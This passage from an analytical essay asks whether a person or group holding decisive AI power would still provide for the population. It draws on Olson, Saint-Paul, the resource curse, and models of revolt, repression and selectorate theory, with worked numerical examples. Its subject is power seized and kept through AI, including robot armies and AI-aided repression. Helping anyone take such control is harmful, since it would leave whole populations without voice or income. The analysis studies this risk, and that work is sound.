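This can make a large difference in the worked example. Suppose public goods also raise the output of the controller's machines, which earn him 10√G. At h = 0.1 he now keeps 11√G − G, so he spends about 30 on public goods instead of 0.25, which is more than he spent when people were fully productive. His subjects keep 5.5 instead of 0.5. If the machines earned him 100√G, his subjects would keep about 50, as much as they did before their productivity collapsed.

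People also become worth more to the controller. With machines earning 10√G, having subjects leaves him 5.25 better off than having none, compared with 0.25 when people were the only users of public goods. The roads are already there, so he can tax whoever uses them at almost no extra cost. A benefit of 5.25 would be enough to stop him displacing people for a gain of 4, although better public goods would probably also raise what machines could earn from the land.

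But the example assumes that people and machines need the same things. Machines don't need schools, vaccines or clean drinking water, and they can work in air that people can't breathe. Thompson argues that a patient AI would limit its pollution because sick people produce less, but that reason disappears once the AI stops depending on their output. A controller could also restrict access to goods that people need. Carvalho expects some public goods to become club goods, which only members can use, and suggests that an elite might keep research on ageing for itself.

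People would benefit most from goods that are useful to machines and hard to keep people from using. Peace is probably the most important of these. A controller who keeps order around widely scattered power stations and mines will find it hard to avoid keeping some order for the people living nearby too, unless it is cheaper to move them.

### Do owners need customers?

People often reply that companies would collapse if nobody could afford their products, so the owners of AI would have to give people money. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, works out when this would be true.

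In Saint-Paul's model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities, then luxuries as they get richer. Each good has a modern production method that belongs to one owner, whom he calls an oligarch. Anyone can use an older, more expensive method, which limits the price the owner can charge. The modern method used to require skilled workers, and their wages supported a middle class that bought luxuries. AI replaces those workers. Everyone then earns the same income from unskilled work, and the makers of luxuries lose their market. The oligarchs control policy and can tax their own profits to pay everyone a basic income.

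Let l be what each person earns from unskilled work and τ the tax rate on profits. The old method costs c₁ per unit and the modern one costs c₂. The number of goods that people can afford is then:

l / (c₁(1 − τ) + c₂τ)

The number rises with the tax, because people spend their basic income on more goods, and the owners of those goods then make profits that the state can also tax. To see who gains, suppose people earn 10 from unskilled work and each good costs 1 to make by the old method and 0.5 by the modern one:

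| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods people can afford | Profit on each good after tax | Total profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 33% | 2 | 12 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 13.3 | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Needing customers gives only some owners a reason to support a basic income. An oligarch who makes the twelfth good sells nothing without a basic income, and if setting policy alone, would set the tax at 33%, just enough for people to afford that good. The maker of the eighth good already sells to everybody and wants no tax.

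Owners as a group lose money by paying a basic income. If they pay out 2, people spend it on two more goods that together cost 1 to make, so the owners get back only half of what they gave. Saint-Paul proves that total profits in his model are highest with no redistribution. If the oligarchs compete to buy influence over policy, the makers of necessities outbid the makers of luxuries and the basic income disappears. A single controller who owned all the companies would care about total profits, and so would choose to have no basic income even without any lobbying.

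Saint-Paul does find exceptions. If popular pressure makes heavy redistribution unavoidable once AI arrives, the makers of necessities may prefer to block AI altogether, which keeps skilled workers employed. The same can happen if oligarchs value running a business for its own sake, since more businesses survive when there is a middle class. A controller who enjoyed presiding over a busy and varied economy might likewise accept lower profits to keep people in work, but a controller with different tastes would have no reason to do so.

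The model also supports the argument about customers more than a world of labour-replacing AI would, because its workers still earn something from unskilled work. If robots did that work too, l would be zero, and the formula would give zero goods at every tax rate. Other people would have only the money the owners gave them, so the owners would lose on every sale because they would be supplying both the money and the goods. A controller who wanted a yacht could have the robots build one without first selling anything.

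## What have rulers done when their income did not come from people's work?

Some governments already live mainly on income that takes few people to produce. An oil field can earn billions of dollars a year with a few thousand workers, many of them foreigners. Economists call such income rent because it comes from owning a resource rather than from the population's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI would put governments and large companies everywhere in the position of an oil state. The name refers to the resource curse, the supposed tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poorer and have worse governments than other countries.

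Drago and Laine start with why powerful organisations look after people. People bring in taxes or profits, which is Olson's reason, and they can also affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. People who have benefited from good schools and courts can demand more, and governments sometimes give in even when it costs them money. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms have done their engineers' laundry because an unhappy engineer might leave for a competitor.

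AI would remove these reasons in stages. Companies would stop hiring junior staff, then replace the layers above them, until some firms had no human employees. Governments funded by taxes on AI would lose interest in educating people, as *Gradual Disempowerment* also argues. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools. People without an income would also lose their bargaining power. A government that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might fall behind rival countries that did not.

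Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries' budgets start to look more like those of oil states, Drago and Laine would take that as a sign that the curse has begun.

Drago and Laine ask why a ruler would bother to tax people when he can get money from resources in the ground. A ruler who wanted as much money as possible would do both, so their argument has a gap when applied to Olson's selfish ruler. In Olson's worked example, that ruler's spending on public goods did not depend on his other income.

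An oil-rich ruler who neglects people must therefore have another reason. Perhaps he is so rich that extra money matters little to him. The surplus of 25 from taxing people would double the income of a ruler who gets 25 from oil, but would add only 1% to the income of one who gets 2,500. The second ruler might decide that the extra 1% isn't worth the trouble of running schools and a tax office, or the risk that educated subjects would organise against him.

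Labour-replacing AI would give a ruler a new income and make people's work less valuable. Oil provides only the income, so evidence from oil states can test only part of the argument.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Most of the research is about whether oil prevents democracy. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, counts hundreds of academic studies since 2001 on the political effects of resource wealth. The usual theory is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously on supporters, so fewer people try to remove him.

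Comparing countries with each other is a hard way to test this, because oil states may have been different before they found oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data that go back to 1800. They looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. More resource income went with less democracy in only eight of them and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

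Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that a country can become more democratic even while oil holds it back. If countries without oil are becoming democratic much faster, oil may still be slowing its move to democracy, so testing for this effect requires comparing oil states with countries that have no oil.

They also point out that most of those two centuries provide very little evidence. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

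Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own data to compare how often countries became democratic before and after this change:

| Period | Yearly chance of a transition to democracy, little or no oil | Oil producers (over $100 per person) | Major producers (over $500 per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a country without oil would have a 56% chance of becoming democratic over 22 years, compared with 29% for an oil producer and 15% for a major one.

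These simple rates may exaggerate the effect of oil, since they include the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, which happened mostly in countries with little oil. Andersen and Ross still find an effect after adjusting for worldwide and regional trends, but its size depends on when they assume the change took place. An extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if they choose 1980, and by nearly five points if they choose 1984. They think government control of the oil money explains the change, but say they can't prove it.

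If they are right, it matters a great deal who collects the rent. Oil did little to keep dictators in power while foreign companies took most of the profit. AI might similarly strengthen a ruler more if the government owns the systems, or can tax them heavily, than if it has to buy access from a foreign company.

Rulers seem to use oil money to make themselves safer. Research from the University of Sussex found that after large oil discoveries, leaders spent more on the military and taxed the public less. After large mineral discoveries, they raised taxes and did not spend more on the military. But a dictator who stays in power longer may still be generous, so these findings don't show how oil affects people's lives.

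### Where the money went in Brazil and Colombia

Brazilian towns provide better evidence on living standards because they share a national government and laws. Towns near offshore oil fields receive royalties even though the drilling employs few local people. In *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2013) compared these towns with others that had no oil. After adjusting for geography, the two groups looked much alike in 1970, before most of the offshore discoveries.

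The money reached the town governments, which reported spending it on public services. According to an earlier version of the study, Caselli and Michaels (2009), towns reported spending almost 20 centavos of every extra real on housing and urban development, 13 each on education and transport, and 10 on health. But the towns did not have more roads, and a larger share of their people lived in favelas.

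An extra million reais led towns to hire about four more teachers five years later. If teachers accounted for all the reported spending on education, each cost about 32,000 reais, or eight times the average income. Average household income did not rise. Among the poorest fifth of households, income rose by about 10 centavos for every extra real the town received per person. If the towns had divided the money equally, everyone's income would have risen by one real.

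Officials may have kept some of the rest. Houses became larger for town employees but not for other residents. In the towns with the most oil, police operations were more common, and so were news reports that linked the mayor to corruption. People could have voted these mayors out, but a survey in the largest oil-producing town found that many residents had little idea how much money the town was receiving.

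The estimates are imprecise, so they may understate how much some services improved. The result also doesn't hold everywhere, since Michaels had earlier found that oil substantially benefited local people in the American South.

These towns may also have wasted money from any source. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, tested this in Colombia, where towns receive both property taxes and oil royalties. Property tax revenue rises by about 25% when a national agency revalues a town's buildings and land, and the agency largely controls the timing. Royalties rise and fall with the world oil price. A mayor has little influence over either, so Martínez could compare the effects of the same amount of money from each source.

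An extra 10,000 pesos per person in property tax raised school enrolment by 1.4% and an index of water quality by 14%. The same amount in royalties had almost no effect on either, even though the law required towns to spend royalties on education, health and water until they met national targets. But higher royalties made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor and remove him from office.

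Property taxes also improved services in towns that received oil money, so differences in how well towns were run don't fully explain the contrast. But a revaluation brought in only about 6,000 pesos per person, whereas the average oil town received 100,000 pesos more per person in 2008 than in 2005. A town might spend a small increase well but waste much of a very large one. Colombia later changed how it shared out royalties, and other economists found that the reform improved incomes, health and education. Towns can therefore use oil money well under some rules.

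Martínez thinks that people pay closer attention to how the government spends money when it comes from their own taxes. This differs from Olson's explanation, since the tax is on property, not work, and the mayor has no legal right to keep what is left over. People get better services because they can complain, protest and vote. If nobody could remove the mayor, he could tax people as heavily as he liked and ignore their complaints. The Brazilian and Colombian studies therefore show that rents can weaken people's control over a government, but they do not directly test whether a selfish ruler stops investing in people.

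### Why some oil states are generous

The Democratic Republic of Congo is Drago and Laine's first example of the resource curse. It has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals give a ruler no income, and the country has also suffered decades of war and misrule.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, estimate that both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both had autocrats who took power in the 1970s and ruled for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

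The comparison with Oman is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, because Oman was already exporting oil in the late 1960s and Equatorial Guinea did not produce much until the 1990s. But fifteen years is long enough to vaccinate children and build schools. In 2012, when Equatorial Guinea's income per head was among the highest in Africa, roughly two in five children of primary-school age were not in school.

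Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979 and made his son vice-president. Olson's theory would have predicted that a ruler with a long reign and an heir would treat the population better. In 2017 a French court convicted the son of laundering embezzled public money, some of which had paid for a mansion in Paris. The family apparently did not need a healthy or educated population to become rich.

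The richest Gulf monarchies show that rulers can also be generous to people whose work they don't need. Citizens of Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates receive free schooling, free healthcare and help with housing, and many have government jobs that the state could do without. They pay no income tax, so their rulers don't provide these benefits to collect more tax from their wages.

Migrants do most of the work in these countries but get much less than citizens do. They make up almost 90% of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and very few can become citizens. Under the sponsorship system, their right to stay has traditionally depended on their employer, although in 2020 Qatar made it easier for them to change jobs.

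One reason is that migrants are easy to replace. Suppose a builder makes his employer a profit of $20,000 a year, and recruiting an equally good replacement costs $2,000. Losing him costs the employer only $2,000. In 1990, Saudi Arabia ended the special residence rights of Yemenis because their government would not support the coalition against Iraq. About 800,000 of them had to leave, and the Saudis hired other foreigners. AI could make people replaceable in the same way while most of them still had jobs.

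Citizenship does not fully protect people either. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since the emir suspended parliament in 2024. Many were women who had become citizens by marrying Kuwaiti men.

Norway and Alaska have shared their oil money in ways that are harder for a leader to reverse. Norway saves its oil income in a national fund, which by 2025 was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. It still taxes wages, so its government benefits when people earn more. Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court allowed it. But voters could respond, and the next governor won office after promising to restore the full amount.

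Institutions that existed before the oil probably explain much of Norway's success. The economist Steinar Holden notes that Norway had long been a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Andersen and Ross likewise report that oil helps autocracies survive but on average has no effect on democracies. Still, few rich democracies have come to depend heavily on oil, and oil has not replaced most people's work in any of them.

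Earlier institutions can't explain Oman, which was an absolute monarchy. Population size affects how much a ruler can afford to spend on each person. Qatar has a few hundred thousand citizens to share its gas income, while Nigeria's oil brings in only a few hundred dollars a year per person. But Equatorial Guinea had fewer people than Oman and about the same resource income per person, so its ruler could have afforded to do much more for its people.

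Eibl and Hertog think the difference is that some rulers need more support. They expect oil-rich autocrats to enrich a small circle of allies unless a serious threat forces them to spend on everyone else. Oman's sultan faced such a threat, since he came to power during a rebellion. With only two countries to compare, we can't rule out that he cared more about his people than Obiang did. But if Eibl and Hertog are right, much of the Gulf rulers' generosity comes from fear, and a controller with decisive AI power might face few such threats.

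### When rulers wanted the land

Obiang had no reason to remove most of his people, because the oil was under the sea. People have often been in greater danger when they lived on land that someone more powerful wanted.

In the Scottish Highlands, clan chiefs valued their tenants partly as soldiers. After the British army defeated the last Jacobite rising in 1746, the government ended the chiefs' military power. Tenants were then worth little more to the chiefs than their rent, and sheep farmers could pay more. Over the following century, landlords evicted thousands of families in the Highland Clearances.

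At first, many landlords tried to keep these people nearby. They moved them to the coast to collect and burn seaweed for its ash, which manufacturers used to make soap and glass. Landlords also supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. But the price of the ash collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars, and in 1846 potato blight left many tenants unable to feed themselves or pay rent. By the 1850s, landlords on some of the same estates were paying for tenants to go to Canada, and forcing some of them onto the ships.

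This is close to the worked example in which a ruler displaces people once their land is worth more to him without them. Highlanders could at least move to Glasgow or Canada, where factories and farms needed workers. If AI replaced workers everywhere, people who lost their land might not find anyone else who needed their labor.

Planters in the American South wanted Native Americans' land and Black people's labour. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour, but in 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 of them to move west. The usual estimate is that around 4,000 died. Planters then used enslaved people to grow cotton on much of the land that the Cherokee and neighbouring nations had lost.

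The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 900,000 in 1800 to almost four million in 1860. Most of this growth came from births, since Congress had banned the import of slaves starting in 1808. The Native American population fell by more than half over the nineteenth century. Disease was a major cause, so the demand for labour doesn't explain the whole difference. But slave owners lost money when the people they owned died, while many settlers gained when Native Americans disappeared. Owners' financial interest gave enslaved people some protection against being killed, but none against being whipped or having their children sold.

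Even the need for labour does not always save people's lives. When the Herero rebelled against German rule in what is now Namibia in 1904, the colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, argued against destroying them, partly because the colony needed them as workers and cattle herders. The government in Berlin gave command of the war to General Lothar von Trotha, who ordered his soldiers to shoot Herero men and drive the women and children into the desert. Tens of thousands of people died, many before Berlin cancelled the order, and the Germans then forced survivors to work.

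These are some of the worst cases. Other rulers bought land or left its inhabitants alone because conquest was too expensive. Selfish autocrats were not always responsible. Many of the white Georgians who wanted Cherokee land could vote, while the Cherokee could not. Democracy protected the people who had a say in it, which is a reason to doubt that a small group sharing decisive AI power would treat outsiders well just because its members voted on everything.

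### How AI differs from oil

An oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers and officials, but AI systems could replace them. Drago and Laine think this would make the intelligence curse stronger than the resource curse.

Rulers of oil states also have to worry about more powerful countries. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in 1990, and the royal family got the country back only because an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. Foreign governments can also restrict a ruler's trade or seize his property abroad. Nobody could effectively do any of this to someone with decisive AI power.

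Oil is valuable because people elsewhere buy it to drive to work or run factories, and they pay for it out of what they earn. A Saudi king therefore has some interest in the prosperity of foreigners, even if he doesn't need his own subjects' work. A controller whose machines could make whatever he wanted would have no such interest.

Oil can also run out or lose its value, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia has been trying to do this through its Vision 2030 programme, while relaxing some restrictions on women. AI will not run out in the same way, so its owners would have less reason to prepare for a time when they might need people again.

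Other differences make the comparison less worrying. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds that most published studies are consistent with a resource curse, but that researchers disagree considerably about its causes. Some of the damage may come from sudden changes in the oil price, or from oil exports that push up the exchange rate and make it harder for other industries to sell abroad. Neither problem has much to do with rulers losing interest in their people, and AI might not cause either one.

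An AI company with strong competitors is also not much like the owner of an oil well. Oil left in the ground can still be valuable years later, but an AI model can lose most of its commercial value within months if a rival releases a better one. The company has to keep spending on research and chips, and keep its customers. This is a good objection to calling the AI companies of 2026 rentiers, but it would no longer apply to one that gained decisive AI power, because that company could stop its rivals from catching up.

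## Would fear of revolt, rivals or supporters make a ruler provide?

Oman's sultan needed his people to stay out of a rebellion, even though he did not need their work. Fear of revolt can lead a ruler to pay for schools and pensions even if he has no encompassing interest in his people's welfare. How much he pays depends on whom he fears and whether he has a cheaper way of dealing with them.

### Why elites gave people the vote

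In the nineteenth century, rich elites in several European countries gave the vote to poorer people, who could then tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites did this to prevent revolution, because a promise of money would not have been enough.

In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, such as after a lost war or during a slump. In such a crisis the elite can offer them money, but it will stop paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. Let y be a poor person's yearly income, T the transfer the elite pays in a crisis, q the chance that any given year brings a crisis, and δ the value now of a unit of income next year. Accepting the elite's offer is then worth as much as a steady yearly income of:

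y + T(1 − δ + δq)

Suppose that a poor person's income y and the transfer T are both 10, δ is 0.95, and a revolution would give each poor person 14 a year forever. If every year brought a crisis, the poor would receive the transfer every year, giving them a steady income of 20, and they would not revolt. If only one year in ten brought a crisis, their income with transfers would be worth about 11.5 a year, so they would revolt even if the elite offered to double their income this year. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, since poor voters will set the transfer at 10 every year. It has to do so to avoid a revolution if crises come in fewer than about 37% of years.

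A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to get the vote, because it can threaten the elite often enough to make the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got Bismarck's welfare state before real democracy. They later corrected the formal result behind this claim, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses, so the exact threshold is less reliable than the general idea.

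In Britain, riots in Hyde Park in 1866 came shortly before a reform that raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. The share of ten-year-olds in school then rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson also quote the prime minister Earl Grey on an earlier reform: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make other errors in presenting the evidence.

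People with power have also shared it for reasons other than fear. Politicians may have extended the vote to win support for their party, although the Conservatives lost the election after they passed the 1867 reform. Values may also have changed. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that this mostly explains why British women got the vote, since the suffragettes did not pose a serious threat of revolution.

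If there is never a crisis, the elite in this model pays nothing and keeps the vote to itself. People who knew this was the last year they could revolt would value the offer of money at only 10.5, so they should insist on power instead. But the vote helps them only if the elite can't take it back, and the model assumes that it can't. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions* mentions many military coups in Latin America that aimed to reduce redistribution. A controller with a robot army would find a coup easier than those generals did.

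### How automation affects the threat of revolt

A ruler with AI could replace more workers, which would make them angrier, and could use force to stop them from revolting. The theory of the franchise leaves out both possibilities, but *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) includes them in one model.

In the model, the economy consists of many tasks, and firms can use either workers or machines for each. Automating a task shifts income from workers to the owners of machines. Firms automate until a machine costs the same as a worker, which also maximizes total output. No firm considers that automating slightly raises the risk of revolution.

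Workers then decide whether to revolt. A revolt succeeds only if enough of them join, but none of them knows exactly how strong the regime is or how many others will take part. Each has a slightly different impression of the regime's strength and joins if it looks weak enough. Joining means giving up a wage, while taking part in a successful revolt brings a reward that grows with the owners' income. Let w be the workers' share of national income and m the strength of the threat, meaning how attractive a successful revolt is. If revolting has no other costs, the regime's chance of surviving is:

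w / (m(1 − w))

With m = 4, a regime has a 75% chance of surviving if workers earn 75% of national income and a 37.5% chance if they earn 60%.

Suppose that a government acts purely for the owners and can respond to the threat only by limiting automation. The owners' expected income is their share of output multiplied by the chance that they keep it. This comes to w/m times total output, or total wages divided by m. Since m is fixed, the government does best for the owners by making total wages as high as possible, which is also a trade union's aim.

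The effect can be large. Here is what the model's formulas give for a simple economy with 10 units of machines and 10 of labour:

| Who decides how much to automate | Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income if no revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms acting separately | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Owners together, with no threat of revolt | 78% | 16.9 | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| Owners together, with a threat they can reduce only by limiting automation | 22% | 16.9 | 13.2 | 3.7 |

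Owners who face no threat automate more than is efficient because this lowers wages. They get a larger share of a smaller output.

Some rulers have held back machines to keep order. Acemoglu and colleagues retell the story of the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, saying he had to feed the poor. Elizabeth I of England gave a similar reason for rejecting a knitting machine.

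### Paying people or repressing them

Owners would rather automate and deal with the threat of revolt in some other way. In the model, the government can tax income and spend the money on public goods that workers lose if they revolt. Or it can repress them, which costs a fixed share of national output and makes a successful revolt unlikely.

Suppose that workers value public goods at three times their cost. Repression costs 30% of output and leaves a 5% chance of revolution, and m is still 4. The table shows what owners can expect under each policy as workers' share of income falls:

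| Workers' share of income | Tax rate that is best for owners | Regime's chance of surviving with redistribution | Owners' expected income with redistribution (% of output) | Owners' expected income with repression (% of output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 94% | 23% | 10% |
| 30% | 44% | 54% | 21% | 38% |
| 0% | 50% | 38% | 19% | 67% |

As workers earn less, they have less to lose and more to gain from revolting, so the government has to tax more and still becomes less safe. Repression costs 30% however poor the workers are, so it becomes the better choice for owners somewhere between the first two rows.

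The table simplifies the model by using the same wage share under both policies. In the full model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the government also chooses how much to automate, and it automates more when it represses than when it redistributes. This makes repression even more attractive to owners.

In the model, if owners can also save and buy more machines, a country may begin by paying workers and switch to repression once it has enough machines. The choice between paying and repressing workers doesn't change when firms can also create new tasks for them, although the model assumes machines could do those tasks too. If the country begins as a democracy, owners eventually gain by overthrowing it, unless voters can impose only low taxes. With the figures used here, once everything was automated, owners would support a coup against any democracy that taxed them at more than 33.5%.

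Governments have responded to angry workers with both repression and compensation. The Mexican state used repression when miners feared losing their jobs to machines, while US authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. Acemoglu and colleagues model why two governments might choose differently, but they do not test the model on data, and they call for systematic evidence.

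Acemoglu and colleagues' conclusion that most economies end in repression depends heavily on the assumption that the threat of revolution is too strong for redistribution to remove completely. Under full automation, the best tax for owners is then 50%, which still leaves some risk of revolution. Owners who redistribute can therefore expect to keep less than half of output. If repression leaves a 5% risk, owners would prefer it unless it cost more than about 47% of output. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost at 65% to show a country that starts by redistributing and later switches to repression. Armies and police forces usually cost a few percent of national income, although repression also does damage that budgets don't include.

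### When the threat is weak, or there is none

Redistribution works better against a weak threat, because a small payment can remove it. Suppose the economy is fully automated and workers value public goods at three times their cost. Extending the formulas to threats that Acemoglu and colleagues left out then shows that a tax rate of m/3 is enough to prevent revolt, as long as m is at most 1.5. Repression again leaves owners with an expected 67% of output.

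| Strength of threat (m) | Tax rate with redistribution | Owners' expected income with redistribution (% of output) | What owners choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | Neither policy |
| 0.3 | 10% | 90% | Redistribution |
| 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Redistribution |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% | Repression |
| 4 | 50% | 19% | Repression |

People therefore get the most when they are dangerous enough that owners will pay them, but not so dangerous that owners would rather repress them. The highest tax that owners would accept here is about 33.5%, because beyond that they would rather pay for repression. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI could make repression cheaper. If the cost of repression fell from 30% to 5% of output, the highest tax that owners would accept would fall to about 10%.

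A government that faces no threat has no reason to tax the owners or repress anyone. It might leave people alone, but they would earn no wages if machines did all the work. The model therefore implies that a perfectly secure and selfish controller would give them nothing.

Someone with decisive AI power might still not be perfectly secure, because people could damage power lines or data centres. Suppose that sabotage would cost the controller 2% of total income, and that payments worth 1% would prevent it. The controller would pay if guarding the sites cost 3%, but not if robots could guard them for 0.5%. If AI had made the economy a hundred times larger, a payment of 1% would equal everything people produce today. But the payments would last only as long as sabotage remained hard to stop, and the controller could also avoid them by moving people away from anything they might damage.

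### Whose support does a ruler need?

Most dictators have more to fear from the people around them than from crowds in the street, and selectorate theory starts from this fact. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020) distinguish the selectorate, which is everybody who has an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, which is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition may include millions of voters, while a military ruler may need only a few dozen officers.

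A small coalition is cheaper to please with private goods, such as money and houses, than with public ones. Suppose a leader has 1,000 to spend. He can build a sewer worth 1 to every resident, or divide the money among his supporters. If he needs 50 supporters, each would get 20 in cash, so they much prefer the cash. If he needs 100,000, each would get 0.01, so they prefer the sewer. Once he needs more than 1,000 supporters, he builds the sewer, which also benefits everyone else in the city.

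The size of the selectorate also matters. A supporter who helps a challenger into office can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. If 5,000 people could fill its 50 places, the chance is about one in a hundred. Supporters will then stay loyal for modest pay, and the leader can keep the rest of the budget.

The theory's originators tested it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) and reported that larger coalitions went with better government on many measures. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) found a serious mistake in these tests. Countries with large coalitions are usually democracies, so a study has to separate the effect of coalition size from the effect of democracy. The 2003 book first removed from its measure of democracy everything that coalition size could predict. This credited coalition size with any effect the two shared, just as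 leaving democracy out would have.

When Clarke and Stone corrected the mistake, 33 of the 70 results either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The book had linked the largest coalitions to nearly 13.5 extra years of life, more than four times the corrected estimate. It had also linked larger coalitions to higher public spending, but after the correction they were linked to lower spending.

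Siverson and Smith, who co-wrote the book, replied with their colleagues. They accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion, and presented new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy. They maintained that coalition size still predicts how much leaders provide in public goods and private benefits. The argument will be hard to settle with this kind of data, because the measure of coalition size comes from the same ratings that researchers use to measure democracy. The theory's logic may be right even if coalition size explains less than the book claimed.

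AI could shrink the coalition. A ruler who replaces soldiers with robots no longer has to pay the soldiers or worry about their families. If AI also runs the ministries, he doesn't need the officials. For a while he would still need some people, such as data-centre engineers, chip-factory managers, and whoever can change the AI systems' instructions. There might be thousands of them, enough to make some shared services worthwhile, but he could limit those services to a guarded town.

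Once a single person has decisive AI power, the winning coalition is empty, because by definition nobody else can remove that person. If ten people share the power, they may need one another's support, but selectorate theory predicts that each would secure it by giving the other nine private goods. Ten people who can have whatever they want might have little to offer one another except more control, which could make their alliance less stable than an ordinary junta. If one of them looked for allies among the public, the public's support might briefly matter again.

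### What rulers have paid for support, obedience and soldiers

Autocrats have often provided for people whose support they needed. Carl Henrik Knutsen and Magnus Rasmussen argue in *The Autocratic Welfare State* (2018) that pensions are especially useful for securing that support. A soldier or civil servant who expects a pension from the regime has a reason to want the regime to last. Knutsen and Rasmussen found that autocracies with major pension programmes were less likely to break down, though this may be partly because stable regimes find it easier to set up pensions. A ruler who provides pensions only to secure support has no reason to pay them to people whose support he doesn't need.

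Autocrats have also built schools, and not only to make workers more productive. Agustina Paglayan shows in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) that most countries greatly expanded primary schooling before they became democratic. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she finds that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand it after civil wars. Chile's government, for example, did so after the war of 1859, especially in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan argues that rulers wanted to teach children to obey.

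Olson's theory would not easily explain this pattern, since a rebellion doesn't make a province's workers more valuable. Fear of revolt explains it much better. But people benefit from such schooling only as a by-product. Children taught to read so that they absorb the government's message can also read other things, and a ruler with an easier way to secure obedience would not need to teach them.

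War gave people another kind of bargaining power. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they fought wars with mass armies. Making the rich pay more seemed fair when the state was forcing poor men to risk their lives. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their top rates much less.

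Many of the governments that raised these taxes had to win elections, so the evidence doesn't show what an autocrat would have done. But it does show that taxes on the rich can depend heavily on military technology. Scheve and Stasavage think the argument for these taxes lost its force once countries stopped fighting with mass armies. Robot soldiers would take that change further by replacing the soldiers who remain.

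There is already some evidence that AI can help a government suppress unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology for the police after protests. In places that had bought more of it, conditions that usually lead to protests, such as good weather, then had less effect. The companies that won these contracts also went on to develop more new software, so repression helped improve the technology.

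The study shows that repression by AI can work to some extent, which is one half of the mechanism that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. It does not show that these local governments cut welfare spending. It also concerns a state that still employs millions of police officers and soldiers, and AI much weaker than the systems of late 2026.

### When fear makes a ruler provide less

Fear may also lead a ruler to provide less. Robinson (2001) argues in *When is a State Predatory?* that roads and schools make it easier for people to organise against a ruler.

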